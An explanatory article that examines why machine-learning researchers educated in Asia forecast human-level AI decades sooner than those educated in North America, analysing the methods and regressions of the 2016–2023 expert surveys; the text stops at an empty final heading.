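# Why AI Researchers Educated in Asia and North America Give Different Dates for Human-Level AI

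## How do surveys measure when researchers expect human-level AI, and how do they record region?

In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) computed both figures in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* from a questionnaire they had emailed to researchers who published at two leading conferences. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, repeated the survey with various collaborators in 2022 and 2023, and the series is now called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Another team, including two members of the first, ran a similar survey in 2019.

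Forecasters use "timeline" to mean an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. The 30-year and 74-year timelines are for groups, and possibly no respondent gave either number. Both depend on how the people who ran the survey defined human-level AI, whom they asked, how they worded the questions, how they turned the answers into curves and averaged them, and how they decided which respondents belonged to "Asia".

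### What counts as human-level AI

The surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for human-level AI. Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore any respect in which being human is itself an advantage, as in serving on a jury, to consider feasibility and not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

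This standard is higher than the one in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2016 team raised it partly because they feared that people had taken the older wording to mean a fairly modest level of performance, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). For the 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues lowered the standard again, asking most of their respondents when machines would collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition leaves out cost and does not require machines to perform every task, so the survey's dates are not strictly comparable with those from ESPAI.

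A smaller share of ESPAI respondents instead dated the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. On paper this is almost the same event as HLMI. Yet in 2016, 2022 and 2023 alike, the group forecast for full automation came more than sixty years later. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, do not know why, but they list some candidates:

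- Only the HLMI question carries the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted.
- Respondents date the automation of four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) before they come to full automation, and thinking through examples may push their dates back.
- Some people may read "automation" as adoption, in spite of the wording.

Whatever the reason, the choice of question moves the answer by decades, and a comparison between regions only makes sense within one question.

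### Why the surveys sample conference authors

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019), in *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, collected estimates of the world's AI workforce that ranged from about 22,000 researchers with doctorates to more than 700,000 people with machine-learning skills, depending on who did the counting and whom they included. A survey team can instead use a conference's list of accepted papers, which gives it a population it can count and email, and in which everyone has had a paper pass peer review.

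The 2016 survey went to 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, two of the most selective conferences in machine learning. The 2019 survey and the 2022 round of ESPAI used the same two conferences. In 2023 the organisers added four venues and wrote to about 20,000 addresses.

Researchers ask these people because they know the technology and have watched it progress, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make them good forecasters. NeurIPS and ICML authors also represent machine learning better than AI as a whole. On this point, Grace and colleagues found some reassurance in a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which AI experts gave a median date of 2061 and roboticists 2065, compared with 2057 for their own respondents. Similarly, the "Asian" respondents are people with papers at elite international conferences, not a cross-section of everyone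 who does AI research in Asia.

### Two ways of asking for a date

A single date would hide how sure or unsure a respondent is, so the surveys collect three points from each person, in one of two ways. Take an invented respondent who receives the *fixed-probabilities* framing. The question names three probabilities, and she supplies the years:

- a 10% chance of HLMI in 15 years
- a 50% chance in 40 years
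- a 90% chance in 100 years

If she had been randomly assigned the *fixed-years* framing instead, she would have been given the years and asked for the probabilities. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the 2016 survey asked about 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The 40 was a mistake, since the other questions used 50, but later rounds kept it for consistency. The 2017 paper gives the dates as 10, 25 and 50, which does not match the questionnaire. If her answers were consistent across framings, she would give less than 10% for year 10, between 10% and 50% for year 20, and exactly 50% for year 40.

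Real respondents' answers depend on the framing. The example answers above are the median answers from people given the fixed-probabilities framing in 2016. Under the fixed-years framing, the median answers were 1%, 10% and 30%. Year 40 therefore corresponds to a 50% chance under the fixed-probabilities framing but a 30% chance under the fixed-years framing. The effect persisted in 2023, when the fixed-years half of the sample reached a 50% chance of HLMI at 34 years and the fixed-probabilities half at 17.

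Grace and colleagues do not know which framing gives more accurate dates, so they use both and weight them equally. Respondents receive a framing at random, so in a large sample, both regions should have similar shares of the questions that produce earlier dates. The framing effect therefore probably does not explain the regional gap, but it is a good reason not to take "30 years" or "74 years" very literally.

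### From three answers to one group forecast

Three points from one framing cannot simply be pooled with three points from the other, because they sit at different places. The analysts get round this by drawing a smooth curve through each person's answers, which supplies a probability for every future year. All of these surveys use the cumulative gamma distribution. It starts at zero today, never falls, and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers fix it: a *shape*, which governs how slowly the climb begins, and a *scale*, which stretches the whole curve along the time axis. When the shape is 2 the formula is short enough to check by hand. With t for years from now and θ for the scale, the probability that HLMI has arrived is

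F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ)

Here are two attempts at fitting the invented respondent, both with shape 2:

| | Year 15 | Year 40 | Year 100 | Sum of squared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | |
| Curve with scale 30 | 9.0% | 38.5% | 84.5% | about 163 |
| Curve with scale 25 | 12.2% | 47.5% | 90.8% | about 12 |

The last column gives the sum of the three squared misses, with each miss measured in percentage points. "Least squares" means that a computer adjusts shape and scale until this sum is as small as possible. The best curve for these answers is very close to the second attempt. It crosses 50% about a year later than she said, and it doesn't pass exactly through her three points because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't.

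Fitting a gamma curve also means assuming that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually, which respondents may not believe. The curve cannot accurately represent the view of someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that HLMI will never arrive. In 2023, when respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", the analysts entered 100 million years. Zhang and colleagues warn readers to keep the assumption of eventual arrival in mind when reading the far end of the curves.

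Grace and colleagues then averaged the probabilities from all respondents' fitted curves for each future year. These averages form a new curve, the *aggregate forecast*. Suppose the group consists of the respondent above (shape 2, scale 25), whose curve reaches 50% at about 42 years, and a more sceptical colleague (shape 2, scale 100), whose curve reaches 50% at about 168 years. In year 40, their probabilities are 48% and 6%, so the aggregate is 27%. The aggregate reaches 50% in year 78, when their probabilities are 82% and 18%.

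Neither of them thinks the chances are even in year 78. A statement such as "researchers give a 50% chance by year X" means that the average of their probabilities reaches 50% in that year, not that half of them expect HLMI by then or that the typical respondent would name that date. The 2017 paper uses the word "median" for such figures, but AI Impacts explains that it refers to the 50% point of the averaged curve, not to the middle respondent.

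Analysts calculate a regional figure the same way, using only that region's respondents. The 30-year figure means that the average probability among respondents educated in Asia reaches 50% around 2046. Among those educated in North America, it reaches 50% around 2090.

Zhang and colleagues instead combined the curves by taking the median shape and median scale parameters across respondents and drawing a single curve from those two numbers. This method is less sensitive to extreme respondents. The choice of method can affect the size of the regional gap, because averaging probabilities can enlarge the distance between two groups.

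### What "Asia" means in these surveys

Grace and colleagues sorted respondents to the 2016 survey by the region of the university where they had been undergraduates. They looked this up in public sources such as academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar, because they had not asked respondents where they came from. The last page of the questionnaire has questions about how much thought respondents had given to HLMI, their research area and whether they worked in industry or academia, but none about country, nationality or education. The region is missing for about 8% of respondents.

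The 2016 survey also counts the Middle East, with 7% of respondents, as a separate region from Asia, and groups it under "Other Regions" when it plots forecasts. The 30-year figure for Asia therefore presumably excludes graduates of universities in Tehran or Tel Aviv.

The region where researchers took their undergraduate degree is a stand-in for where they come from. Studies of AI talent commonly use the degree this way, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it "a rough proxy for country of origin". Zhang and colleagues note that students often take a first degree in the country of their birth, but that the method can misclassify up to 20% of people, a rate they attribute to Zwetsloot and colleagues. The error is probably smaller for regions than for countries, since a Korean who studies in Japan would be assigned to the wrong country but the right region.

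Errors like these are more likely to hide a difference between nationalities than to create a false one. If nationalities really differed by ten years on average, and one person in five on each side were put in the wrong group, the measured difference would be only six years. This holds only if the errors are unrelated to people's timelines, which may not be true, since someone who leaves Asia at eighteen to study in California could well differ from those who stay. The 20% error rate doesn't affect comparisons by place of education, because the surveys record where people studied.

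The surveys group forecasts by the region where researchers studied as undergraduates. Someone who took a bachelor's degree in Beijing and a doctorate in Toronto, and now works in San Francisco on an American passport, is counted under Asia. An Indian citizen who was an undergraduate at Berkeley and now runs a laboratory in Bangalore is counted under North America. The surveys do not measure nationality, and their regional forecasts do not directly measure the views of people who work in Asia. Grace and colleagues sort forecasts by undergraduate region, but when they check who responded to the 2023 survey, they write of "people in Asia" without explaining whether that means residence or schooling.

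The distinction matters because many researchers do not stay where they studied. Grace and colleagues point out that many of their Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia. MacroPolo (2020), the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, found that more than half of top-tier AI researchers worked outside the country where they earned their first degree. China was the largest source of top-tier researchers, and most of those from China had left for the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites studies in which the vast majority of AI talent trained in China lived abroad. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that around 85% of Chinese and Indian students who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States were still there five and ten years later. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which also defines origin by undergraduate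 degree, found that researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of the top-tier talent at US institutions, up from 58% in 2019.

The figures of 30 and 74 therefore group researchers by where they were educated, and many researchers in the two groups may well have worked in the same laboratories. That overlap has probably shrunk since 2016, as more Chinese graduates now build their careers at home. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from The Economist showing that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019.

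## What did the 2016 survey find?

Grace and colleagues ran the survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Their invitation email did not say what the survey was about, because people with strong views on the future of AI might be more likely to respond. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and the team offered a financial reward for finishing it. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) responded.

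Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, and each result is based on answers from far fewer than 352 people. The regional HLMI forecasts come from 211 people: 68 who had been undergraduates in Asia, 64 in North America, 58 in Europe and 21 elsewhere. The paper also gives separate forecasts for China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents.

| Undergraduate region or country | Respondents | Years until the aggregate forecast reaches 50% |
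|---|---|---|
| Asia | 68 | 30 |
| China | 36 | 28 |
| North America | 64 | 74 |
| United States | 53 | 76 |

The aggregate forecast for all respondents gives a 10% chance of human-level AI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Grace and colleagues plot a curve for Europe but don't state when it reaches 50%. *When Machines Overtake Us* (Hans, 2017), an article for the trade site RTInsights, describes the European curve as comfortably in the middle of those for Asia and North America.

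Most respondents in the Asia group were from China and India, with India supplying 20. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and all other Asian countries together supplied 12, too few to draw conclusions about those countries. The North America group was more uniform, with 53 of its 64 respondents from the United States.

The Asian figure is not due to China alone, because the 32 Indian and other Asian respondents, taken together, must have given dates only slightly later than the Chinese did. The regional curve is an average of individual curves, and it stands at 50% in year 30. The Chinese average passed 50% only two years earlier, so by year 30 it can't be far above that level, and the average for the other 32 people can't be far below it.

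The overall figure of 45 years depends on the mix of regions. Of these 211 respondents, 32% were from Asia and 30% from North America. A larger share from Asia would have lowered the overall figure, even with the same opinions within each region.

### What the regression adds

Regional groups may differ in other ways that affect timelines. For instance, if the North Americans were more senior and senior researchers were more cautious, region would appear to matter even if it had no effect of its own. To check, Grace and colleagues ran a regression that compares people from different regions while holding constant their gender, citations, seniority (years since starting a PhD) and which framing of the question they received.

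They took the year in which each respondent's own fitted curve reaches 50% and modelled the logarithm of the number of years until then. Logarithms stop a few very distant dates from dominating the result. The team also used a robust form of regression, which gives less weight to answers that fall far from the rest. Asia is the baseline, so the model compares every other region with it. Leaving out the smaller terms, it looks like this:

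log(years) = 3.65 + 1.05 × (North America) + 0.52 × (Europe) − 0.34 × (fixed-probabilities framing) + …

Each item in brackets equals 1 if it applies to the respondent and 0 if it doesn't. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original quantity, so a coefficient b multiplies the predicted number of years by e^b. For North America, e^1.05 is about 2.9. The table below gives the paper's coefficients and standard errors, along with multipliers and approximate 95% ranges calculated from them.

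| Characteristic | Coefficient (standard error) | Multiplies the years by | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.05 (0.21) | 2.9 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Europe | 0.52 (0.22) | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Middle East | −0.23 (0.37) | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Other regions | −0.27 (0.58) | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| Fixed-probabilities framing | −0.34 (0.17) | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Female | −0.25 (0.39) | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
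| Citations, per standard deviation of the log | −0.10 (0.13) | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Seniority, per standard deviation | 0.10 (0.13) | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.4 |

For a man with average citations and seniority who received the fixed-probabilities question, the model predicts a 50% date 27 years away if he was educated in Asia, 46 years if in Europe and 78 years if in North America. Under the fixed-years framing, the predictions are 38, 65 and 110 years.

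Chance in who answered the survey is a poor explanation for the difference between Asia and North America. The North American coefficient is five times its standard error, and its p-value is zero to five decimal places. Testing many terms makes it more likely that one will show a striking difference by accident, but this result is strong enough to survive a correction for all eight terms besides the intercept. The size of the difference is much less certain, since the data fit a ratio of just under two about as well as one of just over four.

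The regression model's ratio of 2.9 is somewhat larger than the ratio between the headline figures, which is about 2.5 (74 divided by 30). The two can differ because the regression compares individuals' own 50% dates and adjusts for their other characteristics, while the headline figures come from averaged probabilities.

European respondents gave dates about 1.7 times as far away as Asian respondents did, and North Americans gave dates about 1.7 times as far away as Europeans did. The evidence for Europe is weaker (its range starts at 1.1), but it suggests a gradient across three regions more than a divide between Asia and "the West". An explanation that covers only what is special about Asia would miss the difference between Europe and North America, which is half of the gradient.

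The framing of the question had a smaller effect. People who received the fixed-probabilities question gave timelines about 30% shorter. Even if, by chance, everyone from Asia had received that framing and everyone from North America the other, the framing would have made the North American timelines only about 1.4 times as long as the Asian ones, well short of 2.9. The regression also adjusts for which framing each person received.

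Neither citations nor seniority had a detectable effect on the forecasts. The ranges around these estimates allow for modest effects, but none close to the size of the regional difference. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from one region having more senior or more famous respondents. A reader also cannot settle the disagreement by siding with the most accomplished researchers, who were about as divided as everyone else.

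Some of the other estimates are too imprecise to rely on because they come from small groups. Only about one respondent in twenty was a woman, and few respondents came from the Middle East. The Middle Eastern respondents' dates look closer to Asia's than to Europe's, though, so counting the Middle East separately probably had little effect on the 30-year figure.

The regression does not adjust for the country where respondents worked in 2016, the country of their doctorate, their research area, whether they worked in industry, or how much they had thought about HLMI, although the questionnaire asked about the last three. If any of these five factors differs between regions and also affects timelines, the regional coefficient includes its effect.

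### How much the groups overlap

Two groups can differ a great deal on average while many of their members agree. The published standard errors allow a rough estimate of how far that was true here. When an analyst compares a group of 68 with a group of 64, the standard error of the difference is about

s × √(1/68 + 1/64)

where s is the standard deviation of individual answers within a region, measured in logarithms. Setting this equal to 0.21 gives an s of about 1.2. In years, that is a factor of 3.3, so it would be unremarkable for one researcher from a region to give a date three times as distant as another's from the same region.

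If those individual differences follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen respondent educated in North America would give a later date than one educated in Asia about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no regional difference. Undergraduate region therefore tells us something about a researcher's timeline, but it is a poor guide to any one person's view, since the respondent educated in Asia would give the later date in roughly one pair in four.

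Scott Alexander noted on his blog Slate Star Codex that several respondents were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. The respondents seem not to have known how much they disagreed. AI Impacts reports that more than half guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist. Since the typical respondents from Asia and North America were decades apart, many of these people must have been wrong about what their colleagues believed.

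### A yardstick for other disagreements

In the 2018 journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues compared their results with Toby Walsh's survey. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) surveyed 200 authors from two broader AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, whose median dates were slightly later than the machine-learning researchers' 2057. In a footnote, Grace and colleagues call the difference "tiny compared to differences between Asians and North Americans" in their own data, and see no evidence in it that groups of experts differ substantially.

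The arithmetic supports them, since four and eight years are both much less than 44. But the comparison is less straightforward than the footnote suggests, for two reasons.

According to AI Impacts, the 2057 date is the median answer from people who received the fixed-probabilities question, a framing that produces earlier dates. It is not the aggregate forecast, which was 45 years and would give 2061, the same year Walsh's AI experts gave.

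More seriously, the surveys asked about different things. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's older, easier definition, although Grace and colleagues call his question almost identical to theirs. Elsewhere in the same paper, they argue that less demanding definitions ought to produce earlier dates. Yet Walsh's experts gave dates as late as those from Grace's respondents, or slightly later. His experts may have been more sceptical than the machine-learning researchers, though nobody can work out by how much from these two surveys. Respondents may also pay little attention to the exact definition, which would fit the way the 2016 sample treated HLMI and full automation of labour.

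In his survey, Walsh also put his question to 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site that publishes articles by academics. Their median date was 2039, 22 years before the AI experts' and 26 years before the roboticists'. By these measures, machine-learning researchers from Asia and North America were further apart than experts and interested lay readers. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the readers were volunteers who had just finished an article about a poker-playing program, and the definitions differ here too.

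### Could an earlier survey have found the gap?

The best-known predecessor to the 2016 survey is the poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited people mainly through particular events, including a conference on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012, and also wrote to the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Walsh counts 170 respondents, including 72 from the Oxford conference and 29 from the most-cited list.

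Even if Müller and Bostrom had recorded where respondents studied, a regional comparison would have been hard to interpret. Walsh notes that general-intelligence researchers were the group most willing to answer and typically predicted earlier dates than the others. Any region that had sent many people to Oxford would have looked optimistic for that reason alone.

Oren Etzioni's survey of March 2016 had a different limitation. It could not distinguish someone who expected superintelligence in 30 years from someone who expected it in 74. Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. According to Walsh, they could choose between the next 10 years, 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years, and never. Two thirds chose "more than 25 years".

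Half a year after Grace and colleagues' survey, Walsh ran his own, which gave respondents a finer choice of dates. But he groups his experts by field, and breaks down responses by geography only for readers of *The Conversation*.

The 2016 survey seems to have been the first to record where people had studied and also have a large enough sample and detailed enough answers to show a regional gap, so there was no earlier result to check its finding against. Grace and colleagues had not set out to study regions. They found the gap when they sorted the answers by the demographic details they had collected.

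### What the researchers and the press made of it

Grace and colleagues put the finding in a section heading, "Asians expect HLMI 44 years before North Americans", and mention it in the abstract. They also report that respondents from Asia expected particular jobs to be automated sooner. They briefly caution about using undergraduate institution as a proxy for origin, then discuss whether the sample was representative. They do not propose any cause for the gap.

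The AI Impacts summary also gives the 30- and 74-year figures without interpretation, though it does comment on other results. It calls the late overall dates surprising and the wide spread of predictions pretty much as expected.

Survey respondents who thought their timelines differed from the typical researcher's could write down why. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017), a blog post from June of that year, mentions a spreadsheet of 344 columns, more than half of them for written answers. These comments could hardly have settled why the regions differ, though, because nobody asked respondents about region, and they wrote before anyone knew about the regional gap.

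The paper by Grace and colleagues came 16th in Altmetric's ranking of the most discussed articles of 2017, and was covered by outlets including the BBC, *Newsweek*, *New Scientist* and *The Economist*. Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017) presented the regional finding as the answer to whether some group of experts might be more reliable than the rest, saying that age and expertise made no difference to the predictions, "but origin does". This is close to what the paper reports, except that the regression used years since starting a PhD, not age. Slate Star Codex discussed the survey at length but did not mention the regional gap.

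Hans went beyond the evidence by writing that the paper had pointed to "cultural differences", which the researchers supposedly called "inter-subject variation". In the paper, that phrase means that respondents gave very different answers. The article also described the two groups as people from Asian countries and people "living in" North America, although the survey had sorted them by where they took their first degree.

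## Did later surveys find the same gap?

Surveys in 2019 and 2023 again found that researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates for human-level AI than other researchers did, and the ESPAI team reports the same for 2022. The surveys don't clearly show how much the gap has changed. It was 44 years in 2016 and 11 in 2023, but the two figures compare researchers educated in Asia with different groups, and forecasts in general had moved much closer to the present by 2023.

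### The 2019 survey

In September 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. A technical error left some questions out of some questionnaires, so the team sent a corrected version the following March. Of the 524 people who responded, 289 gave usable forecasts for HLMI. Most of the others skipped the forecasting questions. Among the respondents whose undergraduate region the team could find, 39% had studied in Asia, 29% in Europe and 27% in North America.

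These respondents gave dates for the survey's easier version of HLMI, which allows machines to fail at up to a tenth of tasks. Both regions answered under the same definition, so comparing them is still fair, but the definition could affect the size of the gap. If North Americans give late dates mainly because they doubt that machines will master the hardest tasks, an easier definition would bring the two regions closer together. Nobody seems to have tested this.

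As in 2016, Zhang and colleagues ran a regression on the logarithm of each person's timeline. This time North America was the baseline, so a negative coefficient for another region means earlier dates than North Americans gave. They fitted three models: one with demographic characteristics only, one with work experience and background, and one with both sets of variables plus the question's framing and the respondent's view of HLMI's likely impact. The table below gives the main coefficients, with percentages and approximate 95% ranges calculated from them.

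| Term | Coefficient (standard error) | Effect on the number of years | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, demographic model | −0.472 (0.229) | 38% shorter | 2% to 60% shorter |
| Asia, full model | −0.495 (0.230) | 39% shorter | 4% to 61% shorter |
| Europe, demographic model | −0.207 (0.273) | 19% shorter | 52% shorter to 39% longer |
| Fixed-probabilities framing, full model | −0.570 (0.195) | 43% shorter | 17% to 61% shorter |

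The demographic model predicts that a man educated in North America will give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within about 67 years, compared with about 42 years for a man educated in Asia.

Zhang and colleagues describe the Asian timelines as "49% shorter", which overstates the difference. The demographic model's coefficient of −0.472 multiplies the number of years by e^−0.472, or about 0.62, a reduction of 38%. They appear to have read the coefficient directly as a percentage, which works only for coefficients close to zero. They seem to have done the same with the framing effect, reporting −0.570 as "57% shorter" instead of 43%. The 49% also seems to come from the wrong model, because the sentence describes the demographic model but the number matches the coefficient of −0.495 in the full model.

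The paper's text and table are inconsistent on another point. According to the text, only the framing of the question significantly predicts timelines in the full model. But Zhang and colleagues also put a star beside Asia in that column of the table, meaning that its p-value is below 0.05. The star is correct, since the coefficient is 2.15 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The coefficient hardly changes when the team adds citations, type of workplace, familiarity with AI safety, framing and expected impact, but someone who read only the text would think that the regional difference disappears after these adjustments.

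A reduction of 38% means that North American timelines were about 1.6 times as long as Asian ones, compared with 2.9 times in the 2016 regression. Both estimates are imprecise. If the true ratio had been the same in both years, two surveys of this size would still differ by at least this much about 6% of the time. The gap may have narrowed between 2016 and 2019, the 2016 survey may have overestimated it, or the easier definition may have reduced it, but these two surveys are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

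People within each region also disagreed with each other at least as much as before. If the 289 forecasters had the same regional mix as all respondents, the standard errors imply that a randomly chosen North American would give a later date than a randomly chosen Asian about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The same rough method gave 73% for 2016.

As in 2016, Europeans' timelines fell between those of the other two groups. The estimate for Europe is too uncertain to be strong evidence by itself, because the data are also consistent with Europeans having somewhat longer timelines than North Americans.

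The team wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016 to learn how their views had changed. Only 84 replied, and about a dozen of them (14%) had studied in Asia, so this panel doesn't help with the regional question.

### Why the 2019 result needs a caveat

Zhang and colleagues state that none of their significant results on timelines would survive Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, and they ask researchers who cite the results to say so.

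The correction accounts for the number of terms tested. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The full model has 16 terms besides the intercept, so even if none had any real effect, there would be a 56% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests were independent.

Holm's method sets a stricter standard that depends on the number of tests:

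1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests.
3. If it passes, compare the next smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests remaining, and so on.
4. At the first failure, stop. That result and all those after it count as non-significant.

The team doesn't say how many tests it counted, but correcting each model separately is enough to reproduce the paper's statement. The demographic model has seven terms, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The Asia term has the smallest, at about 0.04, so it fails. In the full model, the threshold is 0.05/16, or about 0.003. The framing effect has the smallest p-value in that model, just under 0.004, and narrowly fails, so Asia and all the other terms fail too.

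The 2019 regression also didn't detect the framing effect. The team assigned the framings at random, and the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 all found that the fixed-probabilities framing produces earlier dates, so the regression probably missed a real effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may have fitted too many parameters for the size of their sample.

The correction is also arguably too strict for this question. Holm's method protects against testing many variables and reporting whichever one stands out by chance. But the 2016 survey had already found a gap between Asia and North America, so the comparison and its expected direction were known in advance. A researcher who set out in 2019 to check only that finding would have run one test and needed no correction.

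Even so, a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence, and the range for the Asian coefficient almost reaches zero. The 2019 survey adds some support to the 2016 finding but would not have established a regional gap by itself.

### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts returned to the original definition of HLMI for its survey of June to August 2022. It drew its sample from a random half of the researchers who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because another team was surveying the rest. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that about 4,271 people received invitations and 738 responded. Of these, 461 gave forecasts for HLMI, and their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years.

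The results page for this survey doesn't break the HLMI forecasts down by region. With that breakdown, the survey could have been the best check on the 2016 result, because it used the same definition and the same two conferences and collected almost twice as many forecasts.

In the journal version of their paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues write that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, experts with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI "significantly sooner" than those with one from North America. They report this in a single sentence, which doesn't give the size of the difference in any of the three years. The regional curves in the appendix it cites are from 2023.

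If "significantly" has its statistical meaning here, North American timelines in Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey were presumably at least about 1.3 times as long as Asian ones, and the gap could have been much larger. That ratio is roughly the smallest that would reach significance with 461 forecasts, assuming that the regional mix was like that of 2019 and that individual answers varied as much as in 2016.

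AI Impacts has put an anonymised dataset online, but nobody seems to have published a regional analysis of it. The overall 50% date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060, but was 13 years earlier by the autumn of 2023. A regional comparison for 2022 would show whether the disagreement had already narrowed before that shift.

### The 2023 survey

The 2023 survey is by far the largest of the series. It covered ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* as well as NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues offered participants $50 after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 gave forecasts for HLMI under the original definition. The aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047, 24 years after the survey.

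Respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those from Europe, North America and other regions combined. Grace and colleagues don't give a margin of error for this figure. They plot a separate curve for each region but, as with Europe in 2016, don't state the years in which the curves reach 50%.

Grace and colleagues list much larger groups than before: 624 forecasters educated in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. The Asian group is more than twice the size of the entire 2019 sample of forecasters. If individual answers varied about as much as in 2016, an 11-year difference between groups this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

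Adding four venues probably didn't distort the comparison with earlier years much. People who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who had published only at the new venues gave 50% dates for HLMI that were about three months apart. This comparison covers only the overall forecast, so the regional gap could still differ between the old and new venues.

As in 2016, neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the forecasts. The 2023 evidence on this point is not much stronger than the earlier evidence, because the forecast curves for these two factors are based on only 229 and 208 people. The team apparently looked up citations and career length for only a random sample of respondents.

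After the 2023 result, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the existence of the gap, because most of the people in each survey were new and the direction was the same every time. The repeated surveys do less to rule out a bias that they all share. Each recruited authors from elite venues by email, assigned people to regions by where they earned their first degree, and fitted the same kind of curve to three answers from each person. If one of these choices creates or exaggerates a gap, it would have done so in every survey.

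### Did the gap shrink from 44 years to 11?

The reported gap shrank by three quarters in seven years, mostly because of two changes unrelated to how much the regions disagree.

First, the comparison group changed. The 44-year gap is between Asia and North America, the region with the latest dates in 2016. The 11-year gap is between Asia and everyone else. About half of that combined group was educated in Europe, where researchers gave earlier dates than North Americans in both 2016 and 2019. Including Europeans would make the gap look smaller even if nobody had changed their mind.

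The sample as a whole also gave earlier dates, and when timelines shorten in general, a gap measured in years shrinks too. If every respondent in 2016 had halved their number of years, Asia would have gone from 30 years to 15 and North America from 74 to 37. The gap would have fallen from 44 years to 22, but North American timelines would still have been about two and a half times as long as Asian ones.

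A rough calculation can put the two surveys on the same footing. In 2016, 32% of the forecasters with a known region had studied in Asia, and their aggregate date was 30 years away. The date for the whole sample was 45 years away. If the overall date is roughly a weighted average of the dates of the two groups, the date for everyone educated outside Asia must have been about 52 years away:

0.32 × 30 + 0.68 × 52 ≈ 45

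The same reasoning applies to 2023, when 39% of respondents had studied in Asia, the overall date was 24 years away, and the two groups' dates were 11 years apart.

| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 45 years | 24 years |
| Educated in Asia | 30 years | about 17 years (estimated) |
| Educated anywhere else | about 52 years (estimated) | about 28 years (estimated) |
| Gap in years | about 22 | 11 |
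| Ratio of the two timelines | about 1.7 | about 1.6 |

Changing the comparison group therefore accounts for about half of the 44-year gap. The overall forecast then fell from 45 years to 24. If the remaining 22-year gap had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have been about 12 years, very close to the 11 that Grace and colleagues found. Relative to the overall forecast, the disagreement between researchers educated in Asia and everyone else may hardly have changed.

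These estimates are approximate. The 50% point of an averaged curve is not exactly a weighted average of the 50% points of its parts, and calculating on a logarithmic scale gives 55 years instead of 52 for the non-Asian group in 2016. The calculation also assumes that the 11-year gap, like the 44-year gap, is the difference between two aggregate forecasts. And the 2016 figures come from so few people that the difference of opinion between the groups could have narrowed moderately, or even widened, without being detected. Still, the calculation shows that the gap could have fallen from 44 years to 11 without any convergence of opinion.

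A direct comparison would use the 2023 gap between Asia and North America alone. If North Americans still gave later dates than Europeans, that gap was larger than 11 years.

### Surveys since 2023

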